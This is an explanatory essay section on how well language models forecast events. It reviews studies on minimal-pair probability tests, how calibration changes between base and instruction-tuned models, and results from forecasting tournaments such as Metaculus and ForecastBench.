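A fairer test would give the model two descriptions that differ only in the outcome. Linguists call this a minimal pair. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes the basic method as measuring the surprisal of "The answer is X" and of "The answer is Y". For an election, the pair could be "Roosevelt defeats Hoover" and "Hoover defeats Roosevelt", which use the same three words, so most of the effect of style and topic cancels out. If the first has 3 bits less surprisal, the model gives it 2³ = 8 times the probability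 of the second.

However, the reporting factor can remain. It nearly cancels out when comparing possible election results, but not when comparing "the bank collapsed" with "the bank survived". The false description also has to sound as natural as the true one, and ideally it should describe an outcome people took seriously at the time.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on scientific results in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Experts altered 200 summaries of neuroscience papers published in 2023 so that each reported a substantially different result but stayed coherent, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. Models picked the real summary 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts.

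The researchers also tested simpler explanations for the models' accuracy. When they showed the models only the sentences with the altered result, accuracy dropped sharply, so the models were using the background and methods as well. They found no sign that the models had memorised the papers, and papers from early 2023 were no easier than those from late 2023. The models chose correctly more often when the difference in perplexity was larger, as expected if the difference measures confidence. Base models did better than versions trained for conversation.

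This is the best evidence here that a text predictor's probabilities contain information about results it hasn't read, though it is unclear why they do. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models do equally well with scientific text written backwards, so the skill may not depend on reading it as a person would. The models may also pick up traces of editing, since someone other than the original authors altered the real summaries to make the false ones. The test also counts the result a paper reported as the correct answer, even if that result later turns out to be wrong.

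No published study seems to have used matched pairs to test vintage models on wars, elections or economic events, although suitable models exist. *DatedGPT* covers every cutoff from 2013 to 2024, and *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a similar yearly series for scientific papers and patents. Researchers could give the same pairs to models whose training ended one, three and five years before the event. If the models had any foresight, they should assign the true outcome a higher probability the closer their cutoff was to the event. The researchers would have to check every pair for leaks, because a single misdated article could give away the answer.

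## Are a model's probabilities calibrated before and after training on human feedback?

Base models did better than versions trained for conversation in the neuroscience test, and researchers have found a similar difference in calibration. When a base model gives an answer a 70% probability, the answer tends to be right about 70% of the time. After further training, some models give nearly 100% to answers that are right only 60% of the time. Almost all the evidence comes from exam and trivia questions that people had answered before the training data ended, so it is much weaker evidence about forecasting than it first appears.

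### Why training on text should give calibration

Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its preferred answer on a large group of yes/no questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If the model assigned 60% instead, its average log loss on the group would fall from 0.696 to 0.673. This requires no new knowledge about the questions, because the model only has to detect when it is 70% confident. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to lower its loss, so it will probably make an improvement this simple. Once the model is calibrated, no adjustment of this kind can lower the loss further.

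The argument is easiest to apply to multiple-choice questions, where a single token such as "B" is the whole answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended it to written answers, which can express the same thing in many ways, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They asked a model the same question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as one answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The model is calibrated over meanings if, among questions where the largest group contains 70% of the answers, that group is right 70% of the time.

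Their theory starts with a theorem that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no rule such as "whenever the confidence is 70%, lower it to 60%" would reduce its loss. They then assume that a base model has already learned every easily learned adjustment that would reduce its loss. Earlier work proved a weaker version of this assumption, but there is no full proof.

Whether such an adjustment is easy to learn depends on whether the model can estimate, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each answer. It doesn't need to know which answer is right. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris less likely it has to change the probabilities of its first token, when an answer that starts with "The" could still end in Paris or Rome. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model that can estimate the probabilities of its answers would need only a small extra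 computation to make the adjustment.

The theory leads to three predictions:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer, can break calibration, because it replaces the log loss with a reward.
- Reasoning step by step can break it too, because a model can't foresee the answer to a hard sum before doing the work.

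Nakkiran and colleagues checked these predictions in more than 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the smallest did about as well as the largest. Many of the models trained to follow instructions were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

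Step-by-step reasoning instead made base models underconfident on mathematics. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up much less than 100% of the samples. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 contain scattered mistakes, the confidence in the right answer is only 60%.

They also tested the condition about foresight. For base models of five sizes, they trained a small add-on to predict, from a school-level problem alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Models whose add-ons predicted this more accurately were better calibrated. This is good evidence for the theory because the test doesn't use the correct answers.

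Image classifiers learn from a similar loss, yet Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that they are often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when developers stop training. Developers of image classifiers care about accuracy, so they often keep training after the log loss on new pictures has started to rise, while developers of language models watch the log loss on new text and stop before it rises.

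The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because people often write the wrong answers. This limit matters even more for questions about the future.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change how a model's answers are spread. A forecast for the bank, for example, shouldn't depend on whether the user writes "collapse" or "go under". When they spread the samples over several paraphrases, their uncertainty estimates separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably, though this is a different test from calibration.

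### Early measurements and temperature

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models from Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

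When the researchers replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", calibration became much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. That could be a problem for forecasting, because the eventual winner of an election may not be on anyone's list two years earlier.

In a quick experiment, models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looked badly miscalibrated, but changing a single number, the temperature, largely corrected this on three tests.

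The temperature, T, divides a model's scores for the possible next tokens before the model turns them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together but never changes the order of the options. With two options and the temperature of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used, 99% becomes 86%, 95% becomes 76%, and 50% stays the same. Since one temperature worked on all three tests, RLHF seems to have exaggerated these models' confidence without erasing the information about which answers were doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training could distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature would fix.

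The best-known comparison came a year later, in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. It used part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) for the base model and 0.074 (7.4 percentage points) after post-training, which is all the training that follows the base stage. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show which part made calibration worse.

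Later OpenAI models show a distortion that changing the temperature can't fix on its own. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave its answer a reported probability of exactly 1 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. Changing the temperature raises probabilities to a power, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so it can't separate the safe answers in this group from the doubtful ones. After a more elaborate correction, GPT-4o's calibration error on MMLU was only 4.8%. An error averaged over many questions can be small even if about a quarter of the answers share one confidence level.

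### Newer comparisons of base and tuned models

GPT-4's base version was never public, but several companies now release both the base and chat versions of a model. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six such pairs on MMLU in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested each chat version twice, once with the same prompt as the base model and once with the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The table shows the calibration errors.

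| Model (parameters) | Base | Tuned, same prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning made calibration worse in all six pairs, and the chat template made it slightly worse still. The smaller Gemma model is an extreme case. In chat format, it chose the right answer 58% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.421. A model with the same accuracy that gave 100% to every answer it chose would have an error of 0.42, so the smaller Gemma's probabilities contained almost no information about which answers were doubtful.

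The tuned models also answered more questions correctly, with average accuracy rising from 68% to 72%, and to 73% with the chat template. But the Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.217, and to 0.232 with the template. At least on exam questions, the tuned models are therefore better for picking the likeliest answer, but the base models give better probabilities.

*On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024), an earlier study, compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before and after tuning and concluded that previous work may have overestimated the harm. This conflicts less with the table than it seems to, because tuning affected that model least. The study also found that the comparison depends on how researchers measure uncertainty. When the models could skip the questions they were least sure about, the tuned model chose which to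 skip about as well as the base model or better based on uncertainty about the task as a whole, but consistently worse based on token probabilities.

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) extended OpenAI's GPT-4 analysis to models from five companies and to four sets of multiple-choice questions, from factual recall to expert-level science. They examined the distribution of probabilities as well as the average error. After instruction tuning, many models put nearly all the probability on one option for almost every question. Such a model can have a low calibration error by luck, like the classifier that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence, even though its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

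Results differed among models trained to reason before answering. The probabilities of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral collapsed onto one option because their reasoning settled on an answer early. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, whose reasoning covered several options at length, were about as well calibrated as their base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each company trains its models, but they had no access to the details. The company can't be the whole explanation, because the probabilities of Mistral's reasoning model collapsed while those of its instruction-tuned models, unlike most others, did not.

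Müller and colleagues also compared ways of measuring confidence in long answers from tuned and reasoning models. Only agreement between repeated answers worked well. This method is close to calibration over meanings, which Nakkiran and colleagues had found unreliable for tuned models that reason step by step. The two groups may disagree partly because they define success differently. One of Müller and colleagues' main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A model that gives 50%, 60% and 70% to answers that are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time would have a perfect correlation, even though its confidence would always be 20 points too low.

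### Which part of the training does the damage?

Developers often turn a base model into a chat model in two stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns to predict good answers to sample instructions, usually with the same log loss as in pretraining. Developers then use RLHF to reward it for answers that people prefer. Comparing the base model with the chat model doesn't separate the effects of these stages.

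Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration after each stage of training, starting from Meta's base model LLaMA-7B. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and increasingly so as training continued. RLHF caused no significant further harm. Tuning on Alpaca, a set of examples that an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people, harmed calibration more than tuning on an equally large set written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because Alpaca contains many similar examples.

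Zhu and colleagues' result for RLHF is less convincing. They trained the model on rankings made by GPT-4 rather than people. To save computing power, they also used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. Their experiments show that LoRA limits the damage from instruction tuning, so it may have limited the damage from RLHF too. They conclude only that RLHF might do no further harm to a model that has already been through instruction tuning.

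Nakkiran and colleagues' theory suggests that models lose calibration through training on a reward rather than through instruction tuning, because instruction tuning keeps the log loss that produced the calibration. They compared the base version of Mistral 7B, an instruction-tuned version, and that tuned version after further training with DPO, which learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

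A model that earns a point for each correct answer scores highest by always choosing the most likely one, just as the good guesser in Wagner and Abend's coin example always answers "heads". The reward therefore pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%. If the answer has only a 60% chance of being correct, the model may still have that information, but its token probabilities no longer show it.

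Human preferences can add to this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and others, who found that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during RLHF, often give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are right. They also cite Xiao and others, who blame "preference collapse", in which a model optimised for people's preferences comes to ignore other answers that might be correct.

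Both stages can probably harm calibration. Log loss calibrates a model to the text it is learning from, and in instruction tuning that text is a small collection of mostly confident answers. Training on it several times can lower the loss on those examples while raising it on other text, much as happened with the overconfident image classifiers. This would explain why Zhu and colleagues saw more damage with longer training and with less varied examples. It is also consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, which predicts calibration only on text similar to the training text. Which stage does more harm may well differ between companies.

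### Probabilities stated in words

Most forecasting studies ask a model to write down the probability of an event. This number can be very different from a token probability. For example, a model may assign a 99% probability to writing "60%" next, where 60% is supposed to be the probability of the event.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three ways of asking for confidence. They showed the models each of the four options of an MMLU question in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct. In one version, they measured the probability of the token for "true". In the others, the model wrote a percentage or chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted into a number. These are the calibration errors, averaged over the six pairs of models:

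| Way of asking | Base | Tuned, same prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Written percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Only one option in four is right, so a model that wrote "90%" every time would have an error of 0.65. The tuned models were not much better. The percentages that base models wrote were also poor. For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the error was 0.04 using the probability it assigned to "true" and 0.52 using the percentage it wrote. The model evidently had good information about which answers were right, but its written percentages didn't reflect it. This fits the earlier example of the pundit's column, where a base model's written figure is a prediction of what someone would write.

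The models were also more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. When the same answer appeared in the model's turn of the conversation instead of the user's, average confidence was 16 points higher when measured by the probability of "true", 18 when given as a percentage and 27 when expressed in a phrase. Because an answer's chance of being right doesn't depend on who gave it, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be correct. This might also help with forecasts, but they tested it only on exam questions.

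Other studies disagree on whether to trust token probabilities or stated ones. Tian and others (2023), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that stated confidence was better calibrated in tuned models. Müller and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models mostly wrote the same few high numbers, regardless of whether their answers were right. Both methods also have problems with actual predictions. *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (2024) asked Llama-2-chat 70B how conversations would turn out. Its token probabilities gave worse forecasts than the ones it stated, and they needed correction with known outcomes to be of much use.

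These results support Wagner and Abend's warning that current models' stated probabilities are often poor. A later section describes how developers can improve them by rewarding accurate forecasts.

### Why calibration on exams may not carry over to forecasts

Apart from the conversation forecasts, all these measurements use questions whose answers people already knew when the models were trained. Training can correct poor calibration on such questions. If a model is too confident about history, its training text contains facts that show its errors, and its loss falls when it becomes less confident. The training text contains no such facts about events after the cutoff.

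Suppose governing parties won 70% of a certain kind of election during the period a base model's training text covers. The model gives such a party a 70% chance of winning, which is perfectly calibrated for that period. After the cutoff, voters turn against their governments, and governing parties win only 40% of these elections. The model's forecasts are now 30 percentage points too high. Nothing in its training could have pushed them towards 40%, and further training on the same text would only reinforce the 70%.

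A human forecaster who stopped reading the news on the same day could make the same mistake. But a model has a further problem, because its 70% can mean different things for past and future events. When it gives 70% to an answer about a past election, much of its uncertainty is about what it has read, and its calibration shows that it has learned how reliable its recall is. It can't recall the result of an election in 2028, so it has to judge how uncertain the outcome is. A model could be very good at judging its recall and poor at judging future events, and exam questions test only the first skill.

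Even if a base model stayed perfectly calibrated on text written after its cutoff, its probabilities would match how often documents say an event happened. In the bank example, it would assign a 69% probability to a collapse that has a 20% chance of happening.

No published study seems to have measured how well calibrated base models are on questions that were still open when their training ended. The closest evidence is the neuroscience test, in which base models were right more often when the difference in perplexity was larger. This shows that their confidence contained some information about results they hadn't read, but not that they were right 70% of the time when they were 70% confident.

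Forecasting studies have almost always tested tuned models. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) tested 14 models, all of them instruction-tuned. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading chat and reasoning models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and the models were systematically overconfident even though they were told explicitly to be calibrated. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which used 1,367 real events, strong models had calibration errors of 0.05 or less and weaker ones 0.06 to 0.2. So tuned models can be well calibrated about the future, at least on some sets of questions. But without testing the base versions of the same models, nobody can tell how much of the remaining error comes from tuning and how much from the training cutoff.

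Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff can mislead if the cutoff is misplaced or the later questions are easier. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) made this comparison for six tuned models, which received no news, using 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each of the four Claude models, the Brier scores for the earlier and later periods differed by about 0.03 or less. However, the later period starts on June 30, 2025, and the paper lists later cutoffs for three of these models, including January 2026 for one. Only Claude Opus 4.1, with a cutoff in March 2025, clearly had to forecast all the later questions. It scored 0.183 on them and 0.211 on the earlier ones, where lower is better. Losing access to the answers is unlikely to have improved its forecasts, so the later questions were probably easier for it in some other way.

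*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts a tuned model's confidence to match that of its base version, which doesn't require knowing any answers. This would be useful for forecasting, since the outcomes don't exist yet. But it only works if the base model is calibrated on the questions being asked, and no one has shown this for future events.

In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, dynomight (2023) asked the tuned version of GPT-4 for probabilities on 5,000 questions from Manifold, a forecasting site, that had resolved after the model's stated training cutoff. Events it gave a 20% chance happened 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened 60–75% of the time. Some questions were about strangers' private plans, such as whether the person asking would reach a New York airport by 2pm. Nor could dynomight rule out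 that some answers had leaked into the training data.

A commenter, Tao Lin, expected base models to do slightly better, since some of them are perfectly calibrated. dynomight replied with a possible explanation, that log loss calibrates a model's token probabilities and, through them, the percentages it writes. Another commenter, Sune, objected that this would only make sense if a user described the situation, had the model continue the story many times, and counted how often the event happened. Those frequencies should be calibrated if stories in the training text aren't biased towards certain endings, but the bank example doesn't meet that condition. When the model writes a number instead, its calibration on text only ensures that it writes the numbers people would write. If events that people call 80% likely happen 65% of the time, a model that perfectly predicts their writing will be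 just as overconfident.

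## How do language models score in forecasting tournaments?

A forecasting tournament rules out the leaks that dynomight could not, because entrants submit their probabilities before anyone knows the outcomes.

The organisers write questions with fixed resolution rules, which state what has to happen, by what date, and which source will decide the answer. A tournament could ask "Will the regulator announce before July 1 that it has closed the bank?" but not "Will the bank get into trouble?", which is too vague. Once the outcome is known, the organisers score each entrant's probability against it, using a rule such as the Brier score. Scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so a model's score means little without the scores of people who answered the same questions.

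### From GPT-4 to systems that read the news

Schoenegger and Park (2023) reported one of the first such tests in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*. They entered GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and attracted 843 people. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a superforecaster, the usual term for someone who has repeatedly been among the best in such tournaments.

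On 23 yes/no questions, such as whether India would land a rover on the moon, GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the median human forecast. GPT-4's score wasn't significantly better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. It gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% on 16 questions, while the median human forecast did so on 22.

Schoenegger and Park used the crowd's forecast from the day GPT-4 answered, so people didn't gain from updating later. But GPT-4 had little recent news beyond the background that came with each question, so, as with Daily Oracle, a poor score could reflect either poor judgement or old information.

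In 2024, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* added the missing news through an early harness, a program around a model that lets it search for news, reason in steps and combine several forecasts. A model first broke the question into smaller ones and turned them into search queries. A cheaper model discarded irrelevant articles and summarised the rest. GPT-4 then read the 15 most relevant summaries, listed reasons for and against the event, weighed them, and checked its answer for overconfidence. The harness averaged six such forecasts, some from a version of GPT-4 with further training, and gave less weight to extremes.

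On 914 questions from five forecasting sites, this system had a Brier score of 0.179, while the crowd scored 0.149. The best of the 14 models tested without news scored 0.208. Because this was a backtest, later information could have leaked in through the articles. Still, the system trailed the crowd by much less than GPT-4 had in 2023. It fell furthest behind on questions where the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave very low probabilities. Where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, their scores were about equal (0.238 for the system and 0.240 for the crowd).

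### Good scores from guessing "no"

A model can also score well just by tending to predict that things won't happen. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on 78 questions from a prediction market for Google employees. The questions were open on August 1, 2022, just after the model's training data ended. With a plain prompt, the model scored 0.122 and the market 0.133 (lower is better), so the model appeared to have beaten the market.

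Only about a quarter of the events happened, though. On those, the model did much worse than the market (0.341 against 0.259), and its lead came entirely from events that didn't happen (0.050 against 0.090). The researchers then reworded every question to ask whether the event would fail to happen. On average, the model gave the events a 25% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. The two should add up to 100%, so the model was giving low probabilities to whatever the question described.

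Pratt and colleagues also proposed a weighted Brier score, which averages the score on events that happened with the score on events that didn't. The market beat the model on this measure, 0.175 to 0.196. But the weighted score can penalize honest forecasts. If a quarter of events happen and a forecaster gives each one 25%, the weighted score is 0.31, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The reworded questions are therefore more convincing evidence of the bias. The model wasn't only guessing "no", since giving every event 25% would have earned a worse ordinary Brier score, about 0.19.

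### Ten bots against ten professionals

Metaculus runs regular tournaments for forecasting programs, which it calls bots. Developers compete for $175,000 in prizes a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. In most seasons, a team of professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answers some of the same questions.

The main comparison is the head-to-head score, which Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, defines for a question that resolves "yes" as

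score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the answer is "no", the formula uses the probabilities of "no". Suppose the bots give the bank a 30% chance of collapse and the professionals give it 20%. If the bank collapses, the bots score 100 × ln(30/20) = 41. If it survives, they score 100 × ln(70/80) = −13. If the true chance is 20%, the bots will lose an average of 2.6 points per question. Bots that answered 50% would lose about 19.

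In spring 2026, 173 bots took part, and the professionals answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots for a team using only the questions the professionals hadn't answered, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's comments, while the bots had 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

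Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores since the series began. Negative scores mean that the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
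| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer interval is an estimate from the reported p-value of 0.935, which means that if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in 93.5% of such tournaments. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one but less certain, and the change between them could easily be chance. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were losing about as much as they would by answering 50% on events with a 20% chance. By spring 2026, their average loss was half of what they would lose by answering 30% on those events.

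The teams' forecasts can differ even when the average is near zero. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Individual professionals were still ahead of individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. In summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Combining more bots helped only up to a point. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, because its forecast was the median of many weak forecasts.

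### ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cups

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In the benchmark's first results, Karger and colleagues found that the best models were less accurate than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.41 for the best system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

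Half the questions are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from statistics such as share prices and economic indicators. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system became the first to rank above them on market questions.

The superforecasters last took part in July 2024, so they and Cassi's system have never forecast the same events. For market questions, ForecastBench therefore compares each forecaster with the market price on the questions they answered. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, gives the figures. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100, a lead of 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on later questions.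 On the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50, these leads gave Cassi 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6.

That one-point lead is far too small to show which is better. The 95% interval for Cassi's lead over the market runs from 0.006 to 0.040, and the interval for the superforecasters' lead runs from 0.002 to 0.035. The method also assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, the comparison undervalues the newer systems. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and planned to ask superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

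Only the best systems reach parity. Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 did significantly worse than the market price the organisers had shown them.

The Metaculus Cups are open tournaments in which bots compete alongside ordinary users. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen but treats these results cautiously, comparing them to exhibition matches.

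### Why the verdicts differ

In November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. Two weeks later, Wilson's summer report put the professionals slightly but not significantly ahead. The two claims differ little, since neither source shows a clear winner. The remaining difference comes largely from how the competitions work.

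Dataset questions and some market questions suit a program that can look up a long series of figures and count how often it rose. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July report, cites a market question about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can approach through climate data. The company sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters in a backtest on ForecastBench questions but did worse than the market on a harder set.

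The human opponents also differ. ForecastBench uses forecasts from 2024, while Wilson's professionals forecast in 2026, when leading forecasters were already using AI for research. Many entrants in a Cup answer only a few questions, which makes a high rank easier to reach. In the summer 2025 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 entrants. Only 51 entrants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 37th among them.

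The scoring rule can also change who wins. Suppose the bots give 1% and the professionals 5% to an event that then happens. The Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.90, a fairly small difference, but the head-to-head score is −161, which is more than the bots would lose over 60 questions by answering 30% when the chance is 20%. A bot that is usually good but occasionally far too confident can therefore do well on ForecastBench and badly against Metaculus's professionals.

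### What the entrants are

The top entrants are tuned models in a harness that supplies current news and asks directly for a probability, rather than base models continuing newspaper articles dated in the future. Cassi's harness, for example, generates smaller questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model combine them.

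In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a commercial system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, citing 212 sources, after a five-minute run that cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how to read the question. This agreement is reassuring, but it covers only one question, and nobody will know for a long time whether the forecasts were good.

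Metaculus also enters simpler bots, which all use the same short prompt with different models. The prompt presents the task as a job interview for a professional forecaster. It contains the question, its resolution rules, a summary of recent news, and the day's date. Before writing a percentage, the model has to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the event could happen, and one way it could fail to happen. This prompt resembles the direct prompt that did better than film scripts in Lu's comparison.

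The date in this prompt is the real one, and the news runs up to it, so the model has to predict only the weeks or months between the latest news and the outcome. Given the newspaper report from November 2028, it would have to predict more than two years of events, and it might treat the date as fiction. Tournament scores measure how well models forecast when they have good information and a direct question, so we can't infer from them what the same models would write in response to a future-dated prompt.

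### How much do the news and the harness contribute?

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* measured how much the parts of its system contributed by removing them. Without the fine-tuned version of GPT-4, the Brier score worsened from 0.179 to 0.186. Without the news as well, it worsened to 0.206, almost the same as the best model's score without the system. News therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and the reasoning prompt for very little.

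The market price is particularly valuable information. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the price in the prompt. By Dominus's calculation, the models scored 51.5 on the index without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

How a model searches can also affect its score. *FutureSim* compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with a reference, giving scores below zero to forecasts that were worse than the reference. The model scored well below zero when it could search only once. It also scored below zero when it kept revising its forecasts without new evidence, because each revision made it more confident. It did better when it searched repeatedly.

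*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested a harness in which GPT-5.4 first builds a simple quantitative model of the question and then searches only for the figures it needs. This method used about 12 searches per question and scored 0.080, while searching first used 24 and scored 0.088. But the test covered only 37 events, so a single event could account for the whole difference if it didn't happen and one method had given it 80% and the other 58%.

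In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and different sources of news. Their scores were close, and the bot with Metaculus's usual news service wasn't clearly better than one with no research. This may be because every question comes with some background, or because 297 questions are too few to detect a moderate difference. More reasoning helped more consistently. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher setting.

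Harnesses seem to have become more important as developers have improved them. One of Metaculus's simple bots won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second of 96 in the following quarter. In spring 2026, the best of these bots came 18th of 173. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. Results from the autumn 2025 tournament suggest a similar gap. The five best harnesses beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question, at a time when simple bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month. This probably overstates the advantage of harnesses, because some of the top five in such a large field will have been lucky.

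Building an effective harness doesn't seem to require a large company. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026. Metaculus surveyed developers about their methods and compared 33 features with their bots' scores. No feature had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Using GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, had the strongest association with a high score.

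### Questions that tournaments leave out

Most tournament questions resolve quickly, since organisers want results while the models are still in use. The spring 2026 questions all resolved between January and May. Good scores on such short-range questions are weak evidence that a model can forecast whether a bank will survive the next two years, or the result of an election two years away, because assuming that little will change works much better over weeks than over years.

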